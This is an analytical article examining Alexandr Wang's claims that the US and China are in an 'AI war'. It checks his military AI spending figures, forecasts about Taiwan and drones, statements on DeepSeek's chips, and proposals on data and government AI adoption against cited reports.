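# Alexandr Wang on the US–China AI race and the "AI war"

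## The 2022 essay that declared an "AI war"

Alexandr Wang is an American entrepreneur who co-founded the data company Scale AI and became chief AI officer of Meta in 2025. Since 2022 he has argued that the United States and China are in an "AI war" and that America must win it. He uses the phrase for both the use of AI in combat and the contest over which country leads in the technology. "AI race" is the usual name for the broader idea that the two countries are competing to reach the most powerful AI first.

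Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where American scientists designed the first atomic bombs. His parents, both physicists, had emigrated from China. He dropped out of MIT and started Scale AI with Lucy Guo in 2016. Scale supplies training data, the examples that AI models learn from. A model is a program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. To train a model to find tanks in satellite photographs, people must first mark the tanks in thousands of photographs. Scale organises that work and sells the result to AI companies. It also works for the US Department of Defense.

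A large language model learns from text and produces text; ChatGPT runs on one. A benchmark is a standard test that researchers use to compare models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Wang's 2022 essay is mostly about weapons and doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence.

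### Wang's argument

Wang published *The AI War and How to Win It* on his Substack newsletter in November 2022, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He argues that AI will decide wars, and that whoever wins at AI in this decade will be economically and militarily dominant for the next 50 years. Because China is outpacing the United States, he says, America must change course and seek "AI Overmatch", his term for an overwhelming advantage in military AI.

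Wang begins his argument about warfare with Ukraine, where drones, Javelin missiles and AI-assisted reading of satellite images had helped a smaller country hold off an army that had spent nearly $300 billion in five years. He then turns to games. AI already beat people at chess, go and poker, and a new system, CICERO, had just reached human level at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. Wang expects that in less than ten years AI will command in war the way it plays games, and fleets of autonomous drones will beat human operators on speed and coordination. This is a big extrapolation, because a program can practise a game with fixed rules millions of times but can't practise a war over Taiwan that way.

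Wang's precedent for AI is the atomic bomb, which was developed where he grew up. He credits nuclear weapons with changing the nature of war and deterrence and with much of the "Pax Americana", the relative peace since 1945. He argues that continuing this peace depends on America keeping its lead in AI.

Wang lists seven numbered "facts" to argue that China is pulling ahead. China's 2017 national AI plan described the technology as a "historic opportunity" for "leapfrog development" in national security. Wang reads this as a bet on the innovator's dilemma, the pattern in which an established leader keeps spending on its mature products while a newcomer with less to protect adopts the new technology. He says that the Chinese military outspends the American one on AI and that China wins many of Washington's war games. He attributes the war game results not to AI but to China's strength in cyber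 and electronic warfare and to American carriers and fighter jets being badly suited to the region. He puts China ahead in computer vision (software that interprets images) and at most a year behind in language models.

The next two facts concern China's willingness to use its AI. China spreads disinformation in Taiwan, especially around elections, and Chinese companies such as SenseTime and Megvii built facial recognition that tracks Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Finally, Wang saw a high risk that China would invade Taiwan within five years, in which case America would have to fight with whatever AI it had by then.

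Wang makes four recommendations, the first of which is "data supremacy". He argues that Google and Amazon keep their lead through runaway advantages in data, and that the internet does not contain the data military systems need. America owns by far the largest fleet of military hardware and could collect more of this data than anyone, but its armed forces throw most of it away or leave it on hard drives. (Scale sells this kind of data preparation, and Transformer points out in *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that the race story benefits the people who promote it.) Second, Wang wants the Pentagon to move 25% of its budget to "AI-enabled capabilities" by 2032 and retire whatever it cannot modernise. Third, he wants "AI Grand Challenges", big programmes in areas such as battle planning or target recognition for missiles, because the department's largest AI programme was still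 Project Maven, which dated from 2017. Fourth, he wants the military to train its commanders and personnel in AI.

### The spending comparison

Wang's claim about military spending on AI is his easiest to check. He says China spends $1.6 to 2.7 billion out of a 2020 defence budget of $178 billion, while the United States spends $0.8 to 1.3 billion out of $693 billion. By these figures, China spends about twice as much in absolute terms and about eight times as much as a share of its budget, whether one compares the low ends of the ranges or the high ends. Wang says China's share is ten times as large, apparently because he rounded the shares to 1% and 0.1% before dividing.

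Both ranges appear in *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Harnessed Lightning* draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same numbers, judging Chinese military AI spending "likely on par" with that of the US military. CSET's summary describes the spending as "roughly equivalent".

The difference lies in what counts as AI. Next to the $0.8 to 1.3 billion, Fedasiuk and colleagues list another $1.7 to 3.5 billion of American money for unmanned and autonomous systems. Wang leaves this out. But the Chinese figure includes autonomy, because the researchers searched Chinese contracts for words like "unmanned" and "autonomous" as well as "artificial intelligence", and 121 of the 343 contracts they kept were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles. Putting the missing money back changes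 the picture a good deal:

| | Spending | Military budget | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, AI and autonomy | $1.6–2.7bn | $178bn | 0.9–1.5% |
| US, AI only (Wang's figure) | $0.8–1.3bn | $693bn | 0.12–0.19% |
| US, AI plus unmanned and autonomous | $2.5–4.8bn | $693bn | 0.36–0.69% |

On the like-for-like count, the United States spends more than China in absolute terms, and China's spending as a share of its budget is a little over twice the US share rather than eight times.

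Even this is more precise than the data deserve. To get the $1.6 billion, Fedasiuk and colleagues went through 18,354 public equipment contracts from 2020 and found that 1.9% of them concerned AI or autonomy. They then assumed that 1.9% of the whole Chinese equipment budget, about $86 billion, went the same way. That is a percentage of contracts, not of money, so a $1,300 alarm system counted for as much as a $3 million drone-data platform. The contracts with a published price came to about $49 million altogether. (The $86 billion, moreover, is a slice of the 2021 budget of $209 billion. Had Wang divided by that budget instead of the $178 billion, his eightfold ratio would have come out a little under seven.)

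The $2.7 billion figure is even less reliable. It comes from *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (2019), in which Acharya and Arnold assumed that all the science spending China's finance ministry had not itemised for 2018 was military. They considered this highly unlikely. They also assumed that 60% of this spending was on research and that at most 10% of the research was on AI. This gave them a lower bound of $0.3 billion and an upper bound of $2.7 billion, with "very low certainty", and they asked readers not to cite the individual figures alone. Wang's range for China therefore runs from a lower bound for purchases in one year to an upper bound for research in another. When Acharya and Arnold's estimates came out, MIT Technology Review took them to mean that the United States might be outspending China on defence AI.

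The American spending figures are also uncertain. Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon requested $927 million for AI in fiscal 2020. Bloomberg Government, in *Finding Artificial Intelligence Money in the Fiscal 2020 Budget*, counted $4 billion for AI research that year and wondered whether agencies were relabelling old work to attract funds. Konaev, Chahal and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI*, asked the Pentagon to clarify how its AI and autonomy funding overlap.

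Some of the uncertainty favours Wang. China's largest AI projects are probably secret and so missing from the contracts, and a yuan buys more in China than the exchange rate suggests, so China may well have been spending more than anyone could document. The figures suggest that the two militaries spent amounts of the same order of magnitude, and that China's came out of a much smaller budget. They do not show that China was outspending America in absolute terms, which Wang stated as a fact.

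### Does a lead on benchmarks mean a lead in war?

Wang argued that China was ahead in computer vision because Chinese companies and universities held the top five places on COCO, a benchmark in which programs pick out objects in ordinary photographs. Chinese teams also took first, second, fourth and fifth place in a 2022 contest to detect objects in hazy aerial images, which is closer to a military task. These results show that China had many very good computer vision researchers. To conclude that its army was ahead, one also has to assume that the army can draw on their skill and use it effectively.

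The first assumption holds up fairly well. Fedasiuk and colleagues identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), most of them private technology companies founded after 2010. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) describes how the PLA draws on civilian AI to modernise. The PLA's priorities also fit Wang's worry. CSET's 2026 study of the PLA's AI "wish list" found interest in sensing and surveillance at sea and in space, where image recognition is very important.

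The second assumption is the weak one. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022, written by PLA officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of them worried that the PLA was behind the US military in developing and fielding AI. These worries may be somewhat overstated, because officers in any country have a reason to describe their own side as behind, and the same applies to the gloomy American war-game quotes in Wang's essay. But the PLA also had concrete problems. Fedasiuk and colleagues note that it had trouble getting certain data for its weapons, such as the radar signatures a system needs to recognise targets, partly because it has so little operational experience.

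This last point supports Wang's view that military data is scarce and valuable. But it also means that in 2022 the shortage was hurting China, the country he described as outpacing America. His complaint about the Pentagon, that having the best hardware and the leading companies does not by itself produce military AI, also applies to having the best COCO scores.

### Does a military lead last 50 years?

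Wang never shows how he arrived at the figure of 50 years. His nearest thing to an argument for it is a comparison with the atomic bomb, which fits the history badly. The United States tested its first bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union tested one in 1949, so the American monopoly lasted four years. For most of the peace Wang has in mind, two hostile powers both had the bomb, and the usual explanation for why they did not fight is that each could destroy the other. If AI resembles the bomb, the comparison supports mutual deterrence about as well as it supports overmatch. It does support his more modest claim that a new technology can change warfare within a few years.

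The essay is also in tension with itself. Wang fears that China will leapfrog an America that has spent decades at the top, because leaders grow attached to their old systems. If that can happen to the dominant military power of 2022, it can presumably happen to the AI winner of 2030, well before 50 years are up. Wang also observes that Chinese labs follow American ones within a year, which means the leader would have to renew its lead every year.

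For dominance to last, something has to make the lead grow. The essay's only candidate is data: the army with the most sensors collects the most data, builds better systems and stays ahead. That is possible, but Wang's evidence comes from consumer internet companies, whose users provide new data every day, whereas armies spend most of their time not fighting. A later essay series, *Situational Awareness*, makes a stronger version of the case. It argues that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage, and that superintelligence is therefore unlike stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles. Someone who accepts that premise could accept Wang's conclusion, but the premise concerns machines far more capable than the drones and targeting software of 2022.

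Others doubt even the stronger version. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, quotes a writer who expects a great deal from AI but rejects the idea of a decisive advantage, because the race has no clear end point. On this view, being first with a model matters much less than whether a country can build enough power stations and factories and get its companies and workers to use the technology, all of which takes decades.

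### The predictions, four years on

Wang was most accurate about language models. He wrote that Chinese firms were at most a year behind. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. The gap ranged from four to 14 months, so it exceeded his limit at least once. His evidence only weakly supported his claim, since he cited a Chinese model from August 2022 that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-3, which was by then two years old.

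The more recent reports disagree about the trend, but they stay within his limit. Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the performance gap between the top models at 2.7%. The Associated Press reported in September that China was closing the gap (*As the world debates the risks of AI*, 2026). Two months later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and other pressures could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Epoch AI's data do not fit the essay's headline claim that China is outpacing America, at least for general-purpose models, because every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

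Wang cited Admiral Michael Gilday, then head of the US Navy, for the possibility that China would invade Taiwan in 2023. Robert Delaney of the South China Morning Post reported at the time that Gilday said the navy had to treat the "2027 window" as a 2022 or 2023 window, and added "I can't rule it out." Gilday was talking about readiness rather than forecasting an invasion, and none came in 2023.

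Wang's five years end in November 2027. In March 2026 Reuters (2026) reported that US intelligence agencies had concluded that China does not currently plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. According to the same assessment, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026), Chinese officials recognise that a landing would carry "a high risk of failure". By October American officials thought an invasion before 2028 increasingly unlikely, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). They cited anti-corruption purges that had delayed the PLA's preparations, and Beijing's wish to see how Taiwan votes in 2028.

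The danger may still be real, and the same officials think the risk may rise after that election. *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman, 2026) reports a December speech in which Admiral Sam Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, said that China is increasingly sure of itself but declined to treat 2027 as a set date. Wang also wrote only of a high risk, which can be real even if the event never happens. But he used the date to argue that America had no time, and the people with access to the intelligence now disagree with him on that point.

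The deadline for the drone prediction is late 2032. So far the best evidence for it is the Pentagon's budget requests. The fiscal 2026 request included $13.4 billion for autonomous and remotely operated systems, a total that Sherman (2025) had to piece together from across the budget in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon wants $54.6 billion for a single new autonomous warfare group, as The Cipher Brief reports in *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*. That would be 11 to 22 times what it spent on AI and autonomy together in 2020, and Wang had asked for a tenfold rise in AI development. The categories do not match exactly, and a budget request is evidence of what generals expect of drones, not of whether drones actually beat human operators.

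The 25% target is much further off. The $54.6 billion is 3.6% of a proposed $1.5 trillion, and a quarter would be $375 billion. How far off the target is depends heavily on what "AI-enabled" means, which Wang never defines. If a fighter jet with an AI co-pilot counts at its full price, the Pentagon could reach 25% without buying anything very new. His complaint about inertia has held up better. The Reagan Foundation finds that more than 99% of Pentagon contract money still goes to a few large, established contractors.

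## From congressional testimony to "America must win the AI war"

In 2023 Wang took the essay's argument to bigger audiences. His TED talk, *War, AI and the New Global Arms Race*, opens with swarms of lethal drones that recognise faces. Wang then says America is "already behind" in the AI arms race. He repeats his complaint about the Pentagon's wasted data and also blames the technology industry for treating government work as taboo. He predicts that AI will be the dominant force in war within ten years, and he already sees AI overmatch in Ukraine. His claim about Ukraine is a stretch, because his list of the technologies that held off Russia includes Javelin missiles, which a soldier aims and fires, and he gives no evidence that Ukraine's AI was overwhelmingly better than Russia's.

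On 18 July 2023, Wang testified to a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee. According to the committee's transcript, *Man and Machine* (2024), he presented "AI Overmatch" as a plan with five pillars: more investment, data supremacy, testing and evaluation, new projects modeled on Project Maven, and AI training for the workforce. Testing was the main addition to his 2022 list. He wanted every AI system the Pentagon buys to pass tests against the department's ethical principles. When Representative Elissa Slotkin asked what kept him up at night, he named both systems without proper guardrails and Chinese drone swarms.

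Wang kept coming back to data, which he called "the ammunition in an AI war". He said American military hardware generates 22 terabytes of it a day, far more than the PLA's, and that collecting it in one central repository could create a "pretty insurmountable" advantage. That is a surprisingly small amount, since a single consumer hard drive can hold 22 terabytes. Either the Pentagon generates far more than that or the advantage is modest. Wang was more convincing about which data matter. When asked whether China gains an edge from watching its own citizens, he said that such data would be of very little use for military problems.

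Wang also told the committee that "AI is China's Apollo Project," meaning that China was putting its full industrial base behind AI, as America had once done to reach the Moon. He made the comparison once and didn't develop it. Apollo had one goal and one government agency in charge, whereas AI has no agreed end point and Chinese companies mostly compete with one another. Others had compared AI to the space race before him. Transformer recounts that, after China published its 2017 AI plan, the consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS called the AI contest at least as consequential. Wang usually compared AI to the atomic bomb. He told the committee that AI would have a similar impact, but accepted that it would spread to nearly everyone, which nuclear weapons never did.

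Two of his other answers look odd now. When Representative Ro Khanna asked how far away AGI was, Wang called it an "ill-defined concept" and said predicting its date was often a way to distract from more important matters. He was also optimistic about large language models because he expected China to "squash" a technology it couldn't censor, but eighteen months later he was warning a president about how good China's language models had become.

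### The letter to President Trump

Wang attended Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025. The next day he ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." A code on the page led to a letter on Scale AI's website. In it, Wang describes a "new kind of technological arms race" in which the Chinese government is investing at an unprecedented pace. He writes that Chinese models were more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer are.

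Wang's first proposal is to change how the government spends its AI money. AI depends on compute (the chips and data centres that train and run models), data, and algorithms (the methods by which models learn). According to Wang, leading companies spend about 60% on compute, 30% on data and 10% on algorithms, while the government spends roughly 90% on algorithms. By algorithms he meant things like academic and theoretical research, as Albergotti reported in *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (2025). He wants the government to move towards the companies' split and to outspend China on putting AI to use.

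The letter cites no source for either split, and the comparison may not be fair. Companies buy chips to run products they sell. They have less reason to pay for basic research because their competitors can use the results too, which is the usual argument for government funding. A government that copied Google's budget would partly be buying what Google already buys. Wang's point works better for agencies that want to use AI on their own records, because they need computing power and clean data, which grants for theoretical research don't provide.

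The second step is a task force to review regulations that might hold back an AI workforce. The third is for every federal agency to have its data ready for AI by 2027, and the fourth is for the government to launch an energy plan within 100 days to produce the cheapest electricity in the world. The letter does not mention drone swarms or Taiwan, and the slogan's "war" has become mostly a contest over investment, electricity and government efficiency.

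The fifth step is safety. Wang asks for sector-specific rules and for tests of frontier models, the most capable AI models, to catch unforeseen risks. He also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop standards for testing AI systems. This sets him apart from some others who invoke China. Opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests before release, warned that it would let China take the lead. Still, Wang told Albergotti, "Safety is not the number one goal. Leadership is the number one goal."

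### Three times, ten times

Wang's spending figures are easy to mix up, because the same multiple describes different things in different years.

| Source | China compared with the US | What the figure measures | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 essay, 2023 TED talk | 10 times | Military AI spending as a share of the military budget | CSET estimates, without American spending on autonomy |
| 2023 testimony | 3 times | Total AI spending: by government in his opening statement, by the military in a later answer | Budget shares of 1–2% for China and 0.1–0.2% for the US |
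| 2025 letter | About 10 times | Government spending on AI "implementation and adoption" | None given |

The first two rows are probably the same estimate in two forms. The shares Wang gave Congress, applied to the 2020 budgets in his essay, imply spending of $1.8 to 3.6 billion by China and $0.7 to 1.4 billion by the United States, a ratio of about two and a half to one. So the testimony seems to share the essay's omission. Wang also said the threefold gap held despite record AI investment in the fiscal 2024 budget. Transformer puts the Pentagon's AI request for that year at $1.8 billion. Three times that is $5.4 billion, double the highest estimate for China that Wang had cited eight months earlier.

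When Representative Richard McCormick brought up private investment, Wang agreed that the American total was "incredible" and said the gap was in military AI. But Slotkin soon left out the qualifications, telling the witnesses that China was outspending America by a factor of three or more, and sometimes ten, although the tenfold figure had never referred to the amount spent.

The 2025 figure can't be checked, since the letter doesn't say what counts as adoption. It may be right about the direction, because Chinese policy puts great weight on adoption. But someone who remembered "three times" from 2023 would have concluded that the gap had more than tripled, and nothing in the letter supports that.

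His statements about the models fit together better. In 2022 he put Chinese language models at most one year behind, and in the letter he wrote that they were more than a year behind in 2023. Both can be true if the gap widened when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI's finding of a 14-month maximum gap is consistent with that. Its average of seven months since 2023 suggests a less dramatic recovery than he implied. He was right that the gap had narrowed. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just released R1, a model that works through problems step by step before answering. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) judged that it reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1, which was only four months old. They added that DeepSeek had left out benchmarks on which R1 did not lead, and that Google had released a cheaper model of similar quality a month earlier.

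### DeepSeek's chips

DeepSeek's success raised doubts about the American policy of restricting China's access to advanced chips. Wang offered an explanation on CNBC: "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s." He added that the company couldn't talk about them because of the export controls, Fortune (2025) reported. The H100 was until recently the best chip made by Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" on X.

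Patel and colleagues, who track the chip industry, published a correction to Wang's number within days. They believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, "which is not the same as 50,000 H100". They estimated that only about 10,000 were H100s. If they were right, Wang's number was about five times too high. Another 10,000 or so were H800s, a version for the Chinese market with the same computing power but slower connections between chips. The rest would mostly be H20s, which Nvidia could still sell in China. DeepSeek also shared all of these chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded it.

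Wang's suspicion may still have been sound. Gregory Allen explained in congressional testimony that the H100 was never legal to sell in China, so even 10,000 would be a serious breach and DeepSeek would have good reason to hide them. In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade the controls, according to NDTV's *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. In February 2026 another official said DeepSeek had trained its newest model on Blackwell chips, which are more advanced than the H100, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026). Neither official was named or gave a number that could confirm Wang's.

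Documents released since then suggest that DeepSeek used legal chips, at least for V3, the model underneath R1. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) quotes Nvidia records that put V3's full training at 2.788 million H800 GPU hours. Ten thousand H800s could do that in under 12 days, so DeepSeek didn't need a secret stock of H100s to train it. But DeepSeek published the same figure, and Nvidia may have repeated it. The figure also doesn't cover chips that DeepSeek used for other work.

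The committee's letter better supports Wang's broader worry about military use. It cites procurement records and reports that the PLA has deployed DeepSeek models in military hospitals and mobilisation offices and is testing them for command and intelligence work. Nvidia had helped DeepSeek improve its training when there was no public sign of any military connection. Nvidia responded, in The Standard's *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military*, that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military.

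### A show of hands in Doha

Wang defended his slogan on 23 February 2025 at Web Summit Qatar in Doha. His interviewer, Felix Salmon of Axios, asked the audience who agreed that America must win the AI war. Fewer than six people raised their hands, according to Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025). TRT World's *America's AI war* (2025), a hostile account from Turkey's state broadcaster, reported two. In both accounts, nearly everyone who voted was against him.

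Salmon asked what exactly America was fighting for. Wang replied that nearly every country would end up building its AI on either American or Chinese technology, and that the critical question was which ideologies were "baked into" it. Salmon then asked whether a country in the Middle East or Africa really had a good option, citing Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about how widely American intelligence spied on foreigners through American technology. Wang answered that American technology was better and closer to the values of free speech.

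There is some evidence for ideology in the models. The security firm CrowdStrike, whose tests the House Select Committee on the CCP describes, found that R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on subjects Beijing considers sensitive, such as the Uyghurs. CrowdStrike couldn't establish why. But Salmon had asked about surveillance, and Wang's argument about free speech didn't answer that question. It was also an awkward argument to make in Qatar, a monarchy that restricts speech and whose government had signed a five-year agreement with Scale that day. Wang conceded that models should reflect cultural differences between countries, and said Scale worked on this.

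### Scale's interest in the race

Wang had a lot to gain if people believed him. Scale won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022, and Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's main AI appointees, used to be a managing director at Scale. Wang's proposals also closely match Scale's products. He asked Congress for labelled military data, testing and a trained workforce, and in the same testimony described Scale's work on each. The 60/30/10 split would also help Scale, since the 30% for data would come to $540 million of the Pentagon's 2024 AI request alone.

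Albergotti thinks that dismissing such proposals as self-interested hype is "a huge mistake", because AI is important whoever says so. This is true but incomplete. Someone who started a defence data company out of fear of China would say the same things as someone who talks about China to sell data. The pattern in Wang's errors counts against him. He left out American spending on autonomy, cited multiples without explaining them, and overstated the number of H100s DeepSeek had by a factor of five, and each error made China look stronger or more threatening. He wasn't always alarmist, though. He told Congress that America led in talent and chips and could lead in military data, and his worst forecast, about censorship, underestimated China.

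### Is China racing at all?

Some critics reject the idea of a race altogether. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* argues that American companies are the ones pursuing superintelligence, while China uses AI for long-term development. Transformer points to the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national plan, which focuses on spreading AI through industry and doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't pooled the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require.

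The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI, so the official plans don't show everything Chinese companies are aiming for. But these companies have much less money than their US rivals. Zhipu raised around $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI.

This objection is stronger against people who warn of a Chinese AGI programme than against the Wang of 2023 to early 2025, who had dismissed AGI as ill-defined. His letter was about implementation and adoption, where these critics say China is concentrating. Alvin Graylin, a technology executive who has spent 35 years working with China, shares Wang's frustration with the Pentagon. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, he writes that security approval for a new model can take over a year, and cites reports that the military planned its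 recent operations against Iran with a model that was 20 months old. Graylin agrees that the competition is real but disagrees that anyone can win it for good.

The most worrying objection is that talk of a race creates one. Graylin explains this with two games. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by competing whatever the other does, so talk makes little difference to a single round. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each alone, and each prefers the stag if the other helps. The outcome of a stag hunt depends on what each side expects of the other, so in that situation a campaign to convince Americans that China is at war with them can bring about the conflict it warns of. Graylin thinks the commercial contest resembles a repeated stag hunt and the military one a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and that more communication would help in both.

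There is a little evidence of this happening. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for global dominance. The researcher Samm Sacks told Transformer that, at a meeting in Shanghai that month, a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. Wang's part in it is impossible to measure. China's 2017 plan and other American warnings about it came years before his slogan. He told Congress in 2023 that it would be "a stretch" to say China and America were on the same team about keeping AI under control, citing China's use of facial recognition against the Uyghurs. That is a good reason to distrust its government, but it doesn't show that China would refuse an agreement in its own interest.

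### How close Chinese models have come

By late 2026 it was hard to argue that America had no serious competitor. In July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It ranked behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The same article quotes a report by Ryan Fedasiuk titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". In 2022, Wang had used Fedasiuk's earlier work to claim that China was outspending America.

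Other estimates are less dramatic. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in spring 2026. In July CAISI found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open-weight model at its release but still behind the leading American models. Graylin puts the gap at two to three months. The estimates differ partly because they were made at different times. A strong Chinese release narrows the gap until the next American release widens it again. Expectations can also change quickly. In November Ahmed warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

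The gap in computing capacity is much larger. By Graylin's figures, American technology companies have committed more than $800 billion a year to AI infrastructure for 2025 to 2027, and China is building only a fraction of that. China's chips are one to two generations behind the best Western ones. If computing power were simply "directly related" to how strong a country's AI is, as Wang told Albergotti it will be, Chinese models should be much further behind.

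The explanation may be that matching an existing model takes less computing power than building the first one. Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by three quarters every year. At that rate, a lab that matches an American model eight months late needs only about 40% of the original computing power. Leading takes more, and so does running AI for hundreds of millions of people, which is where a shortage of chips should hurt China most. So far Chinese companies have got around the shortage partly with small, cheap models that customers can run on their own machines. Graylin reports that Chinese models released around the 2026 Lunar New Year came within a few percent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price.

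## How the state should mobilise: data, secrecy and deterrence

In mid-2024, a year after his testimony on military AI, Wang gave Jordan Schneider his fullest account of why data would decide the AI race. Schneider hosts ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter about China and technology, which published the transcript as *Scale’s Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*. Wang had told Congress about the sensor readings that the armed forces throw away, but in this interview he was more interested in how experts think.

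### The data wall

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns from a copy of nearly the whole internet. In post-training, developers make it useful by showing it good examples and rewarding good answers. Wang said that nobody had pre-trained a model massively better than GPT-4, which dated from autumn 2022, and that all the progress since had come from post-training.

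Pre-training had run into what the industry calls the "data wall". Developers had used almost everything on the internet, and people add new material slowly. Wang's proposed solution is "frontier data", material made by experts that isn't on the internet, such as recorded reasoning and long sequences of steps towards a goal. A developer can get a financial analyst's spreadsheets, for example, but analysts almost never write down the thinking behind them. Wang argued that a model can't learn a skill without data that reflects it, so someone has to pay analysts to record how they think.

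One substitute he considered was synthetic data, which models generate themselves. It might triple what a developer has, but he thought it soon becomes repetitive. The other was reinforcement learning, in which models practise in game-like environments and learn from what works. Wang said experts would have to build these environments too, so there was "no free lunch".

DeepSeek's R1, released about half a year later, tested this. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning. The model tried many solutions to maths and programming problems, a program checked the answers, and training strengthened whatever had led to correct ones. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned to reason this way without first being trained on worked solutions that people had written for the purpose, although its underlying model had already seen many worked solutions on the internet. *Superintelligence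 Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) notes that DeepSeek's developers credited their success partly to better algorithms.

Wang partly anticipated this. He named practice environments as one way past the wall, and people do have to write the problems and the programs that check the answers. But a model can practise on one problem thousands of times, and nobody has to write down how an expert would solve it, which was the part he considered scarcest. His claim holds up better for work that no program can mark, such as devising a legal strategy or judging a company's prospects, where experts still have to tell the model what makes an answer good.

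### Does China lead on data?

Wang told ChinaTalk that China has "data factories", where citizens produce data for AI models, and has used them for facial recognition and self-driving cars. He also expected Americans to fight in court over the right to train models on other people's data, and thought Chinese companies probably wouldn't have to. He gave no evidence for this second claim.

Schneider then asked how an American lead in data could last. Less than 1% of ChatGPT's training data was in Mandarin, he said, yet it was 98% as smart in Mandarin as in English. If abilities transfer between languages that easily, a Chinese lab can benefit from English data, and it can steal data that isn't available to download. Wang replied mostly that the world's best experts, who make frontier data, want to live in America. He wanted the country to take in as much top Chinese talent as possible once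 American labs were secure. He also expected America to keep leading in original research, because the best Chinese models were "basically carbon copies" of American ones.

By April 2025 he was gloomier. In written testimony to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, Wang (2025) put China ahead on data, America ahead on compute and the two level on algorithms. He added that whoever wins on data "will almost certainly win the AI race". A month earlier, Hendrycks and colleagues, including Wang, had treated computing power as the dominant factor.

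Wang's evidence that China leads is that its government offers vouchers and tax breaks for data work, has announced seven data annotation bases, and, by Scale's own estimate, spends billions a year on AI-ready data. This shows that China takes data seriously, but it doesn't establish a lead, because he gives no comparable American figure. He does say in the same testimony that Scale alone paid its contributors nearly $500 million in 2024. He also doesn't say what the seven bases produce. If they mostly label photographs, as the earlier data factories did, they don't supply the expert reasoning he considers decisive.

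Another of Wang's figures needs correcting, or at least qualifying. He writes that the PLA signed 81 contracts with language model companies in the first half of 2024. Judging by its headline, the article he cites is about AI in China's public sector, so some of those contracts may have nothing to do with the PLA. Three weeks later, he said at CSIS that the PLA had "over 81" of them.

### From volunteers to a national reserve

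In 2024, Wang proposed a national repository of expert knowledge. America's PhDs would volunteer their expertise, and AI companies and universities would train models on it. This would also give academics, who can't afford large numbers of chips, a way to contribute. If AGI seemed close, he added, "maybe some of it gets drafted." He didn't say whom the government would compel or how. Conscription would be poorly suited to this task, because the value of frontier data depends on the care experts put into it, and a chemist who resents the work can do it badly without anyone noticing.

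In April 2025, Wang proposed to Congress a "National AI Data Reserve" that would hold the government's data in one place, in a form AI systems can use, so that every agency could draw on it. He also wanted tax credits or partnerships to encourage private companies to produce data, and a requirement that each agency start a major programme using AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) within a year. He said agencies had identified over 1,700 uses for AI but had made no real progress on any of them.

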